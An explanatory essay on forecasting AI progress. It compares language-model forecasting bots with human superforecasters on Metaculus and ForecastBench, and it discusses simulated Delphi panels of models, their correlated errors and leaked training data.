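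How far to extend the new line depends on what caused it. If gw is right that two years of delayed work arrived at once, the steep stretch should end when OpenAI has used up the backlog. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. The 13 points on the chart fit both accounts. The break may also be partly an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, though Mowshowitz himself doubts that the shape is an artifact.

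The loss and the capability index show progress at different times. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI's loss hardly changed, while the index rose from 126 to 153. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Loss doesn't reflect that stage at all, as Kaplan notes, but it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be right after pretraining.

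In 2026 the loss, rather than the index, broke from its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Forecasters would do better to follow both measures, because they would have missed the reasoning models if they had followed only the loss, and the change of February 2026 if they had followed only the index.

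### How a forecasting bot works

A language model that forecasts usually runs inside a program, often called a bot, that makes it do research first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the system used by a company called Cassi AI. The system splits the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number.

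In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested bots that typically read 5 to 20 web pages in full per question, took five or six minutes, and cost between $0.14 and $0.55. On 1,367 questions about events in late 2025, the best single bot had a Brier score of 0.130 (lower is better). Averaging four bots' forecasts lowered this to 0.125, although two of the models were clearly worse than the best one. They then built a more elaborate system that scored 0.119. Its written reasons much more often discussed how its own forecast might turn out wrong.

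Metaculus gives all of its own bots the same short prompt. The bots have to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice suits questions about car deliveries better than questions about jumps in AI ability.

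### The record against people

From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared the professionals' median forecast with the median forecast of a team of leading bots, chosen by their results on the other questions.

The bot team's average score was −1.25, where 0 would mean the bots were as accurate as the professionals. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could be due to chance. In the second-quarter 2025 tournament, the bots had scored −20.03. The scale is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1.25 means giving the actual outcome roughly 1% less probability than the professionals did, and −20 means giving it roughly 18% less. Wilson's results for the summer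 of 2026 were similar.

Compared individually, the professionals were further ahead, and nine of the ten beat every bot. Against the professional team, the best bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because the extra members were weaker forecasters. Bots did better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no or multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

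The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Some of its questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and others from prediction markets. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Extending the trend, the institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, it announced that several systems had probably caught up. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

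Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing new AI systems with old human forecasts, because it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024. The institute adjusts statistically for the gap and admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The objection is sound, but the new round with superforecasters that the institute planned for autumn 2026 should resolve it.

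Good Judgment's other objection has held up less well. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that superforecasters still led on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better). By July, Cassi AI's system ranked above them on those questions too.

It isn't clear how much a lead on those questions means, because ForecastBench gives participants the current market price and they can repeat it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August 11, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price, and that none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so on these questions both are about as good as the price.

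The comparison can also be unfair to AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October post noted that the comparison sets one model's forecast against the median of a group of superforecasters, and medians are usually much more accurate than individuals. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argued in July 2026 that the best bots were about six months behind the top professionals, and that even this estimate might be too cautious. Several of the people who disagree about whether AI has reached parity would probably agree that it is close.

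A bot could match superforecasters on every question about share prices and still miss a jump in AI ability as badly as XPT's superforecasters missed the Olympiad gold. In one 2026 test, researchers asked six leading models to forecast scientific advances in eight disciplines, using knowledge from before a cutoff date. The models often described a plausible mechanism behind an advance that later happened. But they did little better than chance at judging whether an advance was feasible, and they consistently predicted that advances would come later than they did. Giving the models more to read from before the cutoff helped but didn't remove these errors.

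A language model trained on text from every subfield may be more useful for finding links between fields than for predicting when advances will happen. A panel organiser could use it to identify which parts of a virologist's work a new training method might affect, then ask specialists about those parts.

### A Delphi panel of models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced all the members of a Delphi panel with copies of one language model. Each of five copies received instructions describing a different professional, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. The five copies made separate estimates with written reasons, read an anonymous summary written by a sixth copy, and then revised their estimates.

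Delphi panels usually estimate quantities that nobody can check, so Lorenz and Fritz also tried questions with known answers. They took three hacking tests on which 10 to 23 AI systems had published scores, hid one result at a time, and had the five copies estimate it in a single round. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as the model, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from guessing the mean of the other results. When Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the AI systems and the tests, the estimates on two of the tests correlated negatively with the true scores.

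On one test, the largest errors came when the hidden system had beaten every system the panel could see. An organiser faces the same situation before a jump. The panelists were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, the workshop on AI and malware by Murray and colleagues, the two small groups of experts had differed by an average of 16.6 points. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of those groups by 5.0 points, and the Claude panel by 12.8. For the contribution of ice sheets to sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both panels of models gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median of 120.

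The models' reasons revealed a mistake in the question about ransom payments. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, but the question was only about victims who pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Repeating a panel like this takes little time or money, so an organiser could rerun one the day after a surprising AI launch.

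### Shared errors, secrets and leaked answers

The five professionals in a simulated panel aren't independent sources. After reading the summary, different personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 points on average, while the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz found that replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the estimates by only 2 to 3 points. By the formula for correlated errors, adding a fifth persona barely improves the combined forecast.

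Running a bot repeatedly has the same weakness. Liptay and colleagues picked 200 questions that had been difficult for an earlier model and had the best bot answer each one eight times. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of these outcomes were probably just unlikely, but averaging more runs would not have helped with any of them. Mixing models from different companies should help more. The maker of the highest-placed open-source bot in Metaculus's spring tournament included xAI's Grok because its errors are less correlated with those of other models. But all of these models were trained on much the same public text, and if most of the people who wrote it dismissed an idea, the models may all assign it a low probability.

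Language models also make some of the mistakes that human panels make about jumps. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters review 130 of the best bot's worst forecasts, and the reviewers found serious reasoning errors in 24. In some, the bot relied on a base rate even though something had disrupted the process behind it. In others, it analysed the question well but then moved to a more conservative number.

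Reading cannot reveal what a laboratory hasn't published, such as OpenAI's loss figures before Pachocki (2026) released them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. An OpenAI researcher on a human panel who was hesitant to disclose those figures might still have raised their forecast without saying why.

Testing whether a bot would have foreseen past jumps is also hard, because a newer model may have read about them in training. Liptay and colleagues froze a collection of over 15 million documents from October 2025 so that their bots couldn't search for later news. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, still appeared to use facts from after the questions were written. A fair test of whether a bot would have foreseen the reasoning models of 2024 would need a model trained before they existed, and such a model is a much weaker forecaster than today's. Organisers therefore have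 to test today's bots on future jumps and wait to score them.
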